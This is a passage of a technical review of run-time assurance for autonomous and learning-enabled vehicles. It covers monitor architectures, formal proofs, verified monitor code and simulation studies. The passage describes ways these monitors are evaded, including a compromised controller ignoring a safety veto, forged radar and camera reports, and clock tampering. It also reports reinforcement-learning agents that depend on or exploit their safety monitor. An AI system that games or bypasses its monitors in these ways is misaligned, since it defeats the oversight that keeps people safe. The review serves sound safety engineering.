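where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. On the edge, α(h) is zero, so h may not fall any further and the machine cannot leave the set. Among the permitted commands, the filter chooses the one closest to what the untrusted controller requested.

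For the braking vehicle, if we ignore the delay, h = d − v²/8 is a suitable function. With α(h) = 0.5h, the filter imposes these limits at 20 metres per second:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 50 | 1 m/s² |
| 90 m | 40 | 0 |
| 70 m | 20 | −2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

The vehicle therefore starts slowing down well before it needs full braking. A different α would let it approach at speed for longer and brake harder at the end.

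The safety proof has two conditions. First, every command that satisfies the inequality must keep the machine in the set. Second, in every state in the set, the machine must be physically able to carry out at least one such command. If a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the second condition fails whenever the filter requires 4, so the designer has to derive h from the weakest braking the vehicle may have. If h were equal to d, the command would not appear in the inequality, because braking changes the speed immediately but the distance only afterwards.

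### The components that ASTM requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269-21, 2021) is a voluntary civil aviation standard for run-time assurance. It applies to aircraft with a "complex function", meaning one that has not gone through the accepted design-assurance process, such as a learned autopilot or a bought-in component without source code. Four trusted components surround that function.

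| Component | Task | On the example aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Input Manager | Checks incoming data for validity and consistency | Compares satellite position with the inertial estimate |
| Safety Monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects who commands the aircraft | Calculates whether a turn can still keep the aircraft inside the boundary |
| RTA Switch | Forwards the selected commands | Forwards either the route planner's commands or the turn |
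| Recovery Function | Generates commands that keep the aircraft in a safe state | Turns for home |

The standard distinguishes the bound that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the braking example, the obstacle is the bound and 60 metres is the threshold. If the aircraft crosses the bound, the run-time assurance system has failed, whatever the complex function did. The 2017 edition listed the delays a designer has to add up when setting the threshold: processing the sensor data, reaching a decision, starting the recovery, and completing it.

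In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the working group that revised the standard, explain that the four components need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed by itself. If an error in route planning could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function all have to meet the strictest level. Developers save effort only if these components are much simpler than the planner. Every condition in which the complex function operates also requires a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must add it or prohibit operation in that condition.

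The ASTM standard does not require a mathematical proof. Developers derive requirements from the standard, include them in the aircraft's specification and verify them using accepted engineering practice. The standard also does not cover the integration of hardware and software, which is a common source of the delays that the calculation depends on.

### NASA's proof of the switch

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, NASA Langley Research Center, 2024) gives a general proof of the Simplex switch. It describes the aircraft as a hybrid program, which combines computing steps with continuous motion, and uses a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof.

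Their model includes a realistic limitation, which is that the monitor checks its condition M only at intervals of up to τ seconds. They prove that the aircraft always satisfies its safety property if three things hold:

- At the start, the safety property is true, and so is either M or a handover condition G.
- While the untrusted controller is in charge, the safety property stays true, and whenever M is false, G is true.
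- From every state in which G is true, the recovery function keeps the safety property true.

G marks the states in which the recovery function can take over safely, so it describes all or part of the recoverable set. The general theorem needs proving only once, but engineers have to prove the three conditions for each aircraft from its equations of motion. A version that lets the untrusted controller regain control has a further theorem about recovering M after a violation, but that theorem shows only that some run leads back to M, not that every run does.

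Slagel and colleagues apply the method to three drone problems. In one, a drone follows another and must stay more than a distance D behind it. While working on the proof, they found that the checking interval τ had to be no longer than the time the drone needs to brake from its highest to its lowest speed.

However, the switching distance printed for this example is too short. With a stationary leader, a drone speed of 20 metres per second, braking at 4 metres per second squared and a check every half second, the formula gives D plus 49.5 metres, but the drone needs D plus 60 metres. The formula treats the drone as braking during the half second before the monitor has detected anything. The printed handover condition is also wrong because it compares a position with a time. The machine-checked files may contain correct versions, but a certifier would have to read the formulas in those files,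 because a proof covers only the statement entered into the theorem prover.

In another problem, two drones fly towards each other along the same line, and the recovery function moves one of them sideways. The manoeuvre has to start when they are 270 metres apart if the required separation is 50 metres, each drone has a maximum speed of 20 metres per second, the sideways acceleration is 4 metres per second squared and τ is half a second. The proof assumes that the other drone continues straight ahead. That assumption may be reasonable for a delivery drone flying between buildings, but not for an opponent's aircraft.

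The remaining problem resembles the boundary rule. A fixed-wing aircraft flies freely inside a circle, and the recovery function turns it back towards the centre if it enters the surrounding ring. The ring must be as wide as the distance flown in τ seconds plus twice the largest turning radius. The aircraft from the earlier example, which flies at 30 metres per second with a turning radius of 160 metres, would need a ring 335 metres wide. Slagel and colleagues call this bound generous. Their model leaves out altitude and wind.

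They treat the untrusted controller as a black box, but in all three problems they assume its speed stays within known limits. Something trusted has to enforce those limits, such as the engine's maximum power or a lower-level controller with its own assurance.

### When the assumptions fail

Designers can allow for a sensor error if they know its maximum size. If the range sensor may read up to 5 metres too far, a trigger at 65 metres restores the guarantee. Jamming and spoofing are harder to allow for, because an opponent chooses the error and can introduce it gradually. Designers must also decide what the monitor should do after rejecting its data. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, for example, does not intervene while a subsystem it depends on has failed. This prevents manoeuvres based on false data but leaves the pilot unprotected.

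A proof that bounds the delay τ at half a second is valid only if the monitor runs that often even when the processor is busy. Engineers can support this assumption by analysing the schedule and measuring the running time, but measurements can miss the worst case. ASTM allows the recovery function to be a human, whose reaction time is then part of the delay. If a remote operator needs three seconds to apply the brakes, the vehicle in the example needs 110 metres. If the radio link is interrupted, the delay is no longer bounded.

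A recovery function can become invalid during the mission, for instance when damage or ice reduces an aircraft's rate of turn. Nagarajan and colleagues advise designers to consider which recovery functions are available when the monitor makes its choice, but the working group left this out of the requirements because it considered this too specific to individual designs. Recovery functions can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a boundary. A design with separate monitors may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

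The most serious problem for military use is that a system may have no safe state to recover to. A parked vehicle remains safe if nothing approaches it, and a circling aircraft remains safe if the airspace stays clear. In combat, a stationary vehicle is an easy target, and an aircraft circling out of range of a missile battery may be within range a minute later. If the designer adds "stay out of range of enemy weapons" to the safety property, the recoverable set shrinks and may become empty, in which case no controller can provide the guarantee. The designer can still prove something weaker, such as avoiding collisions, or remaining safe for a limited time, as in some of the work that Hobbs and colleagues cite. A commander given a proof of collision avoidance has to know that it does not cover survival under fire.

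The release rule for the example aircraft largely avoids this difficulty. Its recovery function keeps the store on board, which requires no manoeuvre and works at any speed or position. Once the store has left the aircraft, however, there may be no means of recovery.

### From an English requirement to C code

In proofs about motion, the monitor is a formula. On the aircraft it is a program, and engineers have to turn a requirement into code without changing its meaning. NASA has developed a series of tools for this. In FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, an engineer writes the requirement in a restricted form of English with fixed places for the condition, component, timing and response. The earlier abort rule might read:

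```
upon abort the weapon_controller shall within 2 seconds satisfy weapon_safe
```

FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic. "Upon" refers to the moment the condition becomes true, so an abort signal that stays on counts only once. An engineer who wants every repeated abort message to start a new deadline has to write the requirement differently.

Another NASA tool, Ogma, translates the formula into the stream language Copilot, whose compiler generates the C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ogma can produce complete monitoring applications for three software frameworks used on spacecraft and robots: NASA's Core Flight System, F Prime and Robot Operating System 2.

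The generated C code contains a function called `step`, which the aircraft's software calls each time the monitor should process new data. The code stores past values in fixed-length arrays. When a rule is violated, it calls a trigger function, which the aircraft's developers must write themselves.

In Copilot, the length of a step depends on the application. An engineer who writes the two-second deadline as 100 steps is assuming 50 steps per second. If an overloaded computer runs only 40 steps per second, the 100 steps take 2.5 seconds, so the C code can raise the alarm half a second late even though it matches its specification exactly.

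### Proving that the C code matches the specification

Scott and colleagues, who include Copilot developers at NASA and engineers at the software company Galois, built CopilotVerifier to check the compiler's output. The tool produces a separate proof for each monitor the compiler generates, rather than a general proof that the compiler is correct. This approach is known as translation validation.

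The paper illustrates the method with a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings and switches the heating on when the average is below 18 degrees and off when it is above 21. The specification treats the readings as an infinite stream, while the C program stores five numbers in an array and overwrites the oldest at each step. The tool has to show that the array always contains the correct five values from the stream.

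1. It checks that the initial contents of the array equal the first five values of the stream. This takes five small proofs.
2. It assumes that the array and the stream correspond at some arbitrary moment, using symbols in place of actual temperatures.
3. It advances both by one step and proves that they still correspond, that the program never reads or writes outside the array, and that both activate the same triggers with the same values. This takes 44 small proofs.

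The second step holds for any moment and any temperatures, so the result holds for every sequence of readings, however long. Computer scientists call this step-by-step correspondence a *bisimulation*. A solver carries out the small proofs, usually without human help.

The tool found faults when its developers ran it on Copilot's test examples. Some generated programs accessed memory outside their arrays, some were invalid C, and some computed different results from the specification. For instance, the sign function returned 1 for zero in C, but the specification defines it as 0. The developers have corrected these faults, which are listed in a public issue tracker. They think random testing would probably have missed some of the memory errors, a few of which had gone unnoticed for a long time. NASA was already using Copilot for experimental vehicles, so the faults are good evidence that a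 compiler in practical use needs this kind of check.

One aerospace monitor detects when an uncrewed aircraft comes too close to another, using their relative positions and velocities. The tool proved in less than a second that the C code raises the alarm exactly when the specification requires it. Other monitors flew on drones at NASA Langley and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite signal. To justify these flights, the team combined the proof with randomised tests and measurements of time and memory, so the evidence that the monitors ran fast enough was empirical.

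Scott and colleagues openly list what they still trust:

- The C compiler Clang has to translate the C code correctly into the intermediate form that the tool analyses. The tool runs Clang with its optimisations switched off, so if the developers use a different compiler or settings for the aircraft, they have to trust that the meaning stays the same.
- The tool's models of that intermediate form and of the Copilot language have to be accurate. For the Copilot model, the evidence is careful engineering and manual comparison with Copilot's interpreter.
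- The trigger functions written by the aircraft's developers must not alter the monitor's memory.
- Any property that a user declares to make a proof succeed, such as an upper limit on an input, has to hold in operation. The tool assumes it without checking it.

Decimal arithmetic is another weak point. By default, the tool treats operations such as division and square root as unknown functions and proves only that the C code applies the same operations in the same order as the specification. This shows that the two agree, but not that rounding errors are small or that division by zero cannot occur. A different setting models basic decimal arithmetic more exactly, but it cannot handle functions such as sine.

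The project took just under a year, compared with several years for fully verified compilers. It is not yet clear whether certifiers will accept the results. The tool can print each small proof with a description of its purpose, and its developers plan to work with auditors on a format the auditors find convincing. Such a proof also supports the claim that a monitor may have no faults, which some reliability calculations depend on.

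### Verified Lola monitors and monitors in hardware

*Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) presents a compiler that translates Lola specifications into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The compiler also adds annotations stating what each part of the program requires and guarantees. If a separate verification toolkit can prove these annotations, the monitor always computes the correct output and never crashes, provided the platform has enough memory.

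The main difficulty is that Lola's definition refers to the whole history of a stream, while the program soon discards old values. The compiler therefore adds a *ghost memory*, which keeps every value but is used only in the proof. The toolkit proves that the working memory always matches the most recent part of the ghost memory. The developers can then delete the ghost memory without changing the monitor's behaviour, so the proof adds no overhead during flight.

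It does add cost during development, as tests on an ordinary dual-core computer show.

| Specification | Time for the proof | Memory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone altitude limits | Median 225 s, at most 600 s | About 0.7 GB | Verified |
| Network traffic | Median about 15 min, longest nearly 90 min | About 3 GB | Verified |
| Drone flight phases, without division | 6 to 16 min when successful | 1.4 to 1.7 GB | Four runs succeeded, two exceeded three hours, four crashed or were inconclusive |

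Spending an hour on a proof before a mission is not a great burden. Variation between solver runs is a bigger problem, because the same monitor may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. A successful run is still valid, but a development team cannot predict whether it will still be able to obtain a proof after a small change to the rule.

The flight-phase example also revealed a fault in the original specification. The rule calculated how often data arrived by dividing by the time between two entries. If two entries have the same time stamp, the rule divides by zero and the monitor may fail. Finkbeiner and colleagues removed the divisions before they obtained their proofs. CopilotVerifier's default treatment of decimal division would not have exposed such a fault, so the slower Lola method is more thorough in this respect.

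The monitors need very little computing time during operation. An interpreter, which reads the specification while running, took 438 nanoseconds per event for the altitude rules, and the compiled monitors were faster. At 50 events per second, the interpreter would use about 0.002% of the available time. A flight computer may be much slower than the test machine, and a larger set of rules needs more time, but the DLR flight computer described earlier kept its normal rate with monitors running. Computing load is therefore a weak argument against monitoring with rules like these.

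Hardware monitors add no load to the flight computer. R2U2, which researchers at NASA and several universities developed, can run on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. It reads data from the aircraft's internal connections and evaluates timed temporal logic formulas in parallel with the flight software, which needs no modification. The monitor takes up space on the chip and uses electrical power, and engineers have to connect it to the right data.

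A proof about a software monitor does not necessarily hold for a hardware version. Copilot can also generate hardware designs, but CopilotVerifier analyses only the C code. RTLola's compiler produces circuit descriptions with notes that link each line to the relevant part of the specification. These notes help a reviewer check the translation, but, as Finkbeiner and colleagues point out, they do not prove the circuit correct.

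### A correct monitor for the wrong rule

All these code proofs compare a program with a specification, so they cannot detect that the specification is wrong. The example altitude monitor that Finkbeiner and colleagues verified raises an alarm when three successive readings are below 200. If altitude is measured from the ground, it will raise the alarm before every take-off and after every landing, because the specification makes no exception for an aircraft on the ground. Division by zero, by contrast, can be recognised as an error without knowing what the engineer wanted.

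The same applies to values supplied from outside. In the monitor for approaching aircraft, the distance and time thresholds for "too close" are inputs. Scott and colleagues proved that the C code handles these inputs as specified, whatever their values. The proof remains valid even if someone loads a distance threshold in metres where the rule uses feet, but the number is then too small and the alarm comes much too late.

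Scott and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks the code against the specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification enforces the intended property. Schwenger recommends trial runs for validation. Engineers can also prove further properties of the specification and have people who did not write it examine the traces it accepts. These methods can reveal mistakes, but no theorem prover can check that the specification matches what a person intended.

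Proofs about motion can close part of this gap by showing that a trigger at 60 metres prevents a collision under stated assumptions and that one at 50 metres does not. CopilotVerifier would accept either number, because C code that triggers at 50 metres matches a specification that sets the trigger at 50. An assurance case therefore has to show that the condition in the monitor's specification is the same as M in the proof about motion, with the same units and checking interval. If two teams work on the two proofs, someone has to make that comparison explicitly.

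## Simulation experiments on monitored vehicles

The proofs in the previous section assume that the monitor receives accurate data and that its intervention reaches the machine. In a simulation, researchers can break these assumptions, for example by training a neural network badly or forging a radar report. They can also repeat each fault many times without wrecking a vehicle. Researchers have run such experiments on a taxiing aircraft, a docking spacecraft and a small swarm that defends a coast against drones.

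### A neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground

Boeing's Deep Taxi platform uses a neural network to guide an aircraft along a runway. Under DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, Collins Aerospace and three partners built a run-time assurance system around it.

The network estimates the *cross-track error*, which is the sideways distance between the aircraft's axis and the runway centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between them. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for this task with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. It receives colour images of 360 by 200 pixels from a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller turns its two estimates into steering commands. If the estimates are wrong, the aircraft may run off the side of the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*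 (2024) lists centreline markings that are obscured or not visible as a possible cause.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that calculate the cross-track error without the network.

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up velocity measurements over time | By default |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | If satellite data are missing or less accurate |
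| Inertial | Adds up acceleration measurements over time | If neither of the others is available |

The inertial monitor is the last choice because its errors accumulate quickly. An accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared causes a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow or halt. The developers generated both components, along with proofs of their correctness, from formal specifications. The contingency manager uses both the aircraft's current position and the position where it would stop if it braked now. An aircraft pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline and braking at 2 metres per second squared drifts another 2.2 metres sideways if it starts at 10 metres per second, but only about half a metre if it starts at 5.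 Slowing down therefore allows time for the network's estimate to improve and avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

To produce failures, Cofer's team deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In the published examples, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no run counts, failure rates or figures for unnecessary stops, although reducing unnecessary stops was one of the aims. The demonstration is good evidence that the components work together, but it doesn't show how often they would fail.

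Taxiing is also a favourable case because the aircraft can stop. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and a safe backup that are easier to verify than the network. His team's next problem was collision avoidance in flight, where the aircraft cannot stop and the guarantee depends on assumptions about the other traffic.

Developers can also try to repair the network itself. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes a toolkit that searches simulated runway scenarios for failures of a Boeing taxiing network, then helps debug and retrain it. Such repairs reduce how often a monitor has to act, but how the network behaves in situations nobody simulated remains unknown.

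### Agents that learn under a monitor

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Run-time assurance during training lets the agent experiment without crashing. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), run-time assurance is also the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly. However, an agent that never experiences the results of its worst commands may not learn to avoid them.

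Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), from Vanderbilt University, the Air Force Research Laboratory and a research contractor, tested this with 880 agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They distrusted earlier work in the field because almost all the claimed advantages of safe learning methods disappeared when they reran published studies and corrected unequal test conditions. They therefore trained ten agents for every combination of settings, each from a different random starting point, and tested every agent 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off.

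The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. In the docking task, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The monitor enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft nears the target. Some monitors used a formula for the recoverable set, while others simulated the recovery function from each state. In some experiments, the agent also lost reward each time the monitor intervened.

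The table shows results for agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and a monitor that switches to a backup controller.

| Task and type of monitor | Penalty for interventions | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, simulated recovery | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, simulated recovery | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, simulated recovery | no | 50% | 44% |
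| 3D docking, simulated recovery | yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D docking, formula | no | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking, formula | yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its reward and success drop significantly when the monitor is off. They found that agents sometimes become dependent. The result varied with the random starting point, so two agents with identical training could differ. Penalties made dependence less likely but did not rule it out, and the team left the effect of penalty size for later work. A developer who retrains an agent would therefore have to test the new version with the monitor off, even if the old version passed.

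Agents can also depend on the monitor in ways the success rate doesn't show. The unpenalised agents in the fifth row docked almost as often without the monitor as with it, but without it they broke the speed limits about 155 times per run, compared with about once for agents that had received penalties. When the monitor was on, it intervened in roughly 240 of the 350 time steps in the unpenalised agents' average run, so they relied on it for most of the approach.

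Training backfired when the researchers recorded the monitor's corrected command as though the agent had chosen it, expecting the agent to learn the correction. With the formula-based monitor, none of the PPO agents trained this way docked in the 2D task. On the pendulum, they stayed within bounds for all 200 time steps with the monitor but for an average of 65 without it.

The docking evidence comes mainly from agents trained with PPO. Agents trained with another algorithm, SAC, docked in at most 6 per cent of the 2D runs with the formula-based monitor, partly because the rewards had been designed for PPO. Hamilton and colleagues also found that penalising violations without a monitor during training was consistently among the best methods, which suggests that a simulated agent may not need a monitor until training ends. For training on real hardware, where a crash is expensive, they recommend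 combining a monitor with penalties.

A spacecraft can obey the speed rule as printed and still arrive too fast, which the simulation counts as a crash. The rule permits 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance, which is 0.24 at the 20-metre edge of the docking zone.

Whether an agent's reliance on its monitor matters depends on the claims in the assurance case. If the monitor always works, a reliant agent is as safe as any other. *Learning When to Act* (2026) treats the monitor as something the agent can exploit. Its agents choose a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Removing the monitor and its penalty cut the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor also strayed much further from its target state without them. But a monitor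 may have to switch itself off when its data are invalid, as the F-16's ground collision system does, and if the agent has learned to rely on it, both layers of protection fail together.

### A swarm that needs agreement and authority

The Guarded Swarms design is for groups of uncrewed vehicles whose software an opponent may have compromised. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, built the first executable version, a simulation with two quadrotors and one ground vehicle on a 400-metre stretch of coast. A small drone approaches from the sea at 6 metres per second. Before the vehicles respond, several conditions must hold:

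1. Radar and a radio receiver both indicate a drone within three seconds of each other. The software then records a candidate.
2. A camera confirms the object within three seconds of the candidate. The software then records a confirmed threat, which is valid for ten seconds.
3. A supervisor's authorisation for the same target is valid while the threat is still valid. The software then creates a mission.
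4. The nearest quadrotor intercepts the drone, and the ground vehicle observes it.

An authorisation lasts 15 seconds. An acoustic sensor also reports contacts, but the chain does not require it. The researchers ran each of the following conditions 20 times.

| Condition | Missions | Where the chain stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approach | 20 | did not stop |
| Radio receiver classifies the drone as civilian | 0 | no candidate |
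| Camera confirmation arrives too late | 0 | no confirmed threat |
| Supervisor refuses | 0 | no mission |
| Drone approaches from the rear | 0 | no confirmed threat |
| Authorisation 10 s after the first confirmation | 20 | did not stop |
| Authorisation 20 s after the first confirmation | 0 | no mission |

In the 60 runs with conflicting, stale or unauthorised evidence, the swarm correctly did nothing. It also did nothing when a real intruder came from the rear, because the fixed camera never detected the intruder. A count of missions that did not happen therefore includes both correct restraint and failure to defend, and a commander needs to know which of the two a test measured.

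The late authorisation failed because the supervisor had only about 18.5 seconds to respond. The camera saw the drone for about 8.5 seconds, and the last confirmation remained valid for another ten. Extending the validity gives the supervisor longer to think, but the evidence may be older when the vehicles act. At 6 metres per second, the intruder moves 60 metres in ten seconds. Borghoff and colleagues recommend basing the limit on the time people are expected to need as well as how often the sensors report.

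They also found that the software underestimates the age of its evidence. When it combines reports into a confirmed threat, it stamps the result with the current time, so it treats camera evidence that is already two seconds old as valid for ten more seconds. They know how to correct this but postponed the change because it would have affected all their measurements.

### Where the veto takes effect

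Each vehicle also has a safety board that checks the vehicle's distance from obstacles, tilt, battery and altitude, and can block any movement command. The board is designed to be built from analogue circuits outside the software, but in the simulation it is a separate program that receives only the vehicle's own sensor data.

The researchers first relied on the vehicle's controller to stop the vehicle when the board reported an unsafe command. They then added an independent gate that forwards a command from the controller to the autopilot only if the board has approved it. They tested both arrangements with two attacks that sent a quadrotor toward a building.

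| Attack | Controller applies the veto | Independent gate applies the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Forged mission, controller intact | 0 of 10 runs ended in a collision | 0 of 10 |
| Compromised controller that ignores the veto | 10 of 10, at 4.9 m/s | 0 of 10, stopping 5.9 m away |

The board and its rules were the same in both columns. With the controller compromised and no gate in place, an average of 18 unsafe commands per run reached the autopilot. With the gate, none did. This is the clearest result in the study, because the researchers changed only one component and the result held in every run. For the release rule on the example aircraft, this means that no path to the release mechanism may bypass the check.

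The test also illustrates the recoverable set. By default, the board vetoes when an obstacle is less than 1.5 metres away, but a quadrotor at 5 metres per second needs about 4 metres to stop. The veto would therefore come too late to prevent a collision, even if no attacker could bypass the gate, so the researchers raised the threshold to 10 metres for the quadrotors.

An attacker can also target the board's clock. When the researchers held the clock at zero, the board could not determine the age of its data and vetoed everything, which grounded a healthy vehicle in all ten runs. When they froze the clock at a plausible time, the board never detected that its sensors had stopped sending data, although it still reacted to a new reading that showed an obstacle nearby. The researchers recommend a separate timer on the board that other software cannot change.

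A collision during development exposed a different weakness. An early version of the software reassigned the target whenever a different quadrotor became the nearest, and it sent both quadrotors to the same point. The safety boards were running, but each quadrotor measured distance with a single forward beam, and the other aircraft approached from outside it. After the impact the board detected the excessive tilt, but it could only command the aircraft to hold its position, which does not right an overturned quadrotor.

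### When the monitor shares the system's view

The two quadrotors collided because the monitor had no data about the danger, but a monitor can also have wrong data. In another test, Borghoff and colleagues switched off the simulated sensors and inserted forged radar, radio and camera reports of a drone that did not exist. The software recorded a confirmed threat in all ten runs. A mission followed every time the scripted supervisor authorised a response, and never when the supervisor refused. The independent gate does not protect against this, because flying toward an empty point in the sky breaks none of its rules.

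Human authorisation was then the only barrier, and it is weaker than it looks because a real supervisor who sees only the forged reports has no better information than the software. The supervisor would need another source, such as an observer on the coast, to be an effective check.

A monitor that shares the system's sensors or classifier can approve a wrong action because the mistake is already in the trace it checks. This is the *perception limit* of monitoring. Under the earlier rule, for example, the aircraft may release a weapon only over an enemy vehicle. If its image classifier labels an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, the condition holds in the trace and the monitor permits the release.

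The opposite error is also possible. In the runs with conflicting evidence, the researchers made the radio receiver label the intruder as civilian traffic, and the swarm did not respond. That is the right outcome if the label is true, but the same rule would also stop the swarm from responding to an attacker that can imitate a civilian radio link.

The taxiing system avoids part of the problem because its satellite and inertial monitors do not use images. Its vision monitor is less independent because it looks for the same painted line as the network, so worn or covered markings can cause errors in both. The vision estimate also resets the satellite monitor's position and may provide the inertial monitor's starting point, so a vision error could spread to the other two.

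A monitor may also lack information about the mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a civilian car whose planner skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up its fuel budget. Monitors that checked only for collisions and similar dangers received no data about the mission and detected none of these faults in 108 runs. With one such monitor, the car completed 44 per cent of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that predicted the effect of each command on the rest of the mission raised this to 73 per cent. It also reduced entries into restricted areas from 31 to 15 per cent of runs.

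Tsai and Hariri also tried a monitor that checked the mission rules against only the current state. It detected 41 per cent of the faults, but the car completed only 44 per cent of its missions because the warning often came too late to save them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One partial remedy is *out-of-distribution detection*, which tests whether an input resembles the network's training data. In the taxiing system, Cofer uses such a detector to decide when the aircraft may resume normal speed after a temporary slowdown or halt, while the position monitors still detect when it is leaving the centreline. This division is sensible because an unfamiliar image does not always lead to a wrong estimate.

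Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes detectors based on *conformal anomaly detection*, which his group at Vanderbilt University has evaluated on airport images, driving data and an autonomous underwater vehicle. The method works roughly as follows:

1. A second network learns to represent the training images and gives every image a score for how strange it is.
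2. Engineers record the scores of a separate calibration set of normal images.
3. During operation, the detector calculates what share of the calibration images are at least as strange as the new one.
4. If that share falls below a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

With a threshold of 1 per cent, about one normal image in a hundred triggers a false alarm, so a camera that delivers 30 images per second would produce about 18 false alarms a minute. Engineers can wait for several strange images before raising an alarm, just as the speed readings had to disagree three times in a row, but the alarm then comes later.

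The method guarantees the false alarm rate as long as conditions match the calibration set, but it gives no such guarantee for missed dangers. A decoy tank may look just like the tanks in the training images, and a forged report can copy a genuine one exactly, so the detector finds nothing unusual in either. Harmless snow may also trigger it for a whole mission. For a military user, the method is more useful against changes of season, light or terrain than against an opponent who is trying to deceive the network.

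Another approach is to monitor the network's output. Pasareanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, replaces the network in a mathematical model with a simpler description of its possible behaviour. A verification tool derives the conditions that the network's outputs must meet to keep the system safe, and a monitor checks them in operation. These conditions have a firmer basis than an engineer's guess. However, a monitor that checks only the outputs may accept a series of estimates that is consistent but wrong.

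### Comparing sensors

Cross-checks between sensors help when the sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose two detectors each make a mistake in one image out of 100. If the mistakes are independent, both are wrong in one image out of 10,000. If fog causes both to fail in one image out of 200, they are both wrong at least 50 times as often. An assurance case that relies on two sensors therefore has to show what they have in common, including the weather, the power supply, the training data and the network that carries their reports.

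The forged reports in Guarded Swarms show that an attacker who can write to a shared network can make radar, radio and camera reports agree, even though the sensors work on different physical principles. Authenticated messages would make this harder, but they would not help if the attacker deceived the sensors themselves with a physical decoy.

Requiring sensors to agree also makes the swarm vulnerable to losing one. When Borghoff and colleagues disabled the radar, the radio receiver or the camera, the swarm formed no mission in any of the 20 runs for each case. Only the acoustic sensor was dispensable. The rule that prevents action on a single false report therefore lets an opponent stop the defence by jamming a single sensor. Designers could instead require agreement between any two of three sensors, which would tolerate one loss but make a threat easier to fake. The choice depends on whether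 a wrong interception or a missed intruder would be worse, which a simulation cannot determine, although it can measure how often each occurs.

### What still needs hardware

Borghoff and colleagues list what their simulation can test and what it cannot.

| Aspect | Tested in simulation | Needs hardware or people |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | Credible, because the real autopilot software runs | Flight tests |
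| Coordination | Rules, time limits, release of missions | Real networks and contested radio links |
| Safety board | Which rules trigger and when, logical independence | Physical independence, reactions within microseconds, cutting power to the motors |
| Sensing | How the software combines reports | Accuracy of real detectors |
| Human oversight | No action before authorisation | Real deliberation and the operator's display |

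The third row concerns the design's central claim that the safety board still works when an attacker controls the entire computer. But in the simulation, the board ran on the same computer as everything else. In a separate test, it took about 100 to 190 milliseconds to react to an obstacle, and in one of five runs, one unsafe command out of 400 got past it. The researchers attribute this to timing delays in the shared software, which analogue circuits would not have. The simulation also omitted several planned protections, including thrust limits, overheating protection, a radio guard signal and a physical emergency stop.

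Three of the four authors designed the architecture themselves, and they describe the results as tests of whether the program conforms to its specification. They acknowledge the small number of runs. Ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 28 per cent. They also found that their own test software had caused some long delays they had first blamed on the camera, so they now check every run automatically before including it in the analysis.

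The reinforcement-learning experiments leave out even more. Hamilton and colleagues gave the agents exact positions and speeds, and left sensor noise and the transfer to real robots for future work. The laboratory's researchers have since used small drones in place of spacecraft, according to *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024). The drones add real motors and delays, although they do not move like spacecraft in orbit.

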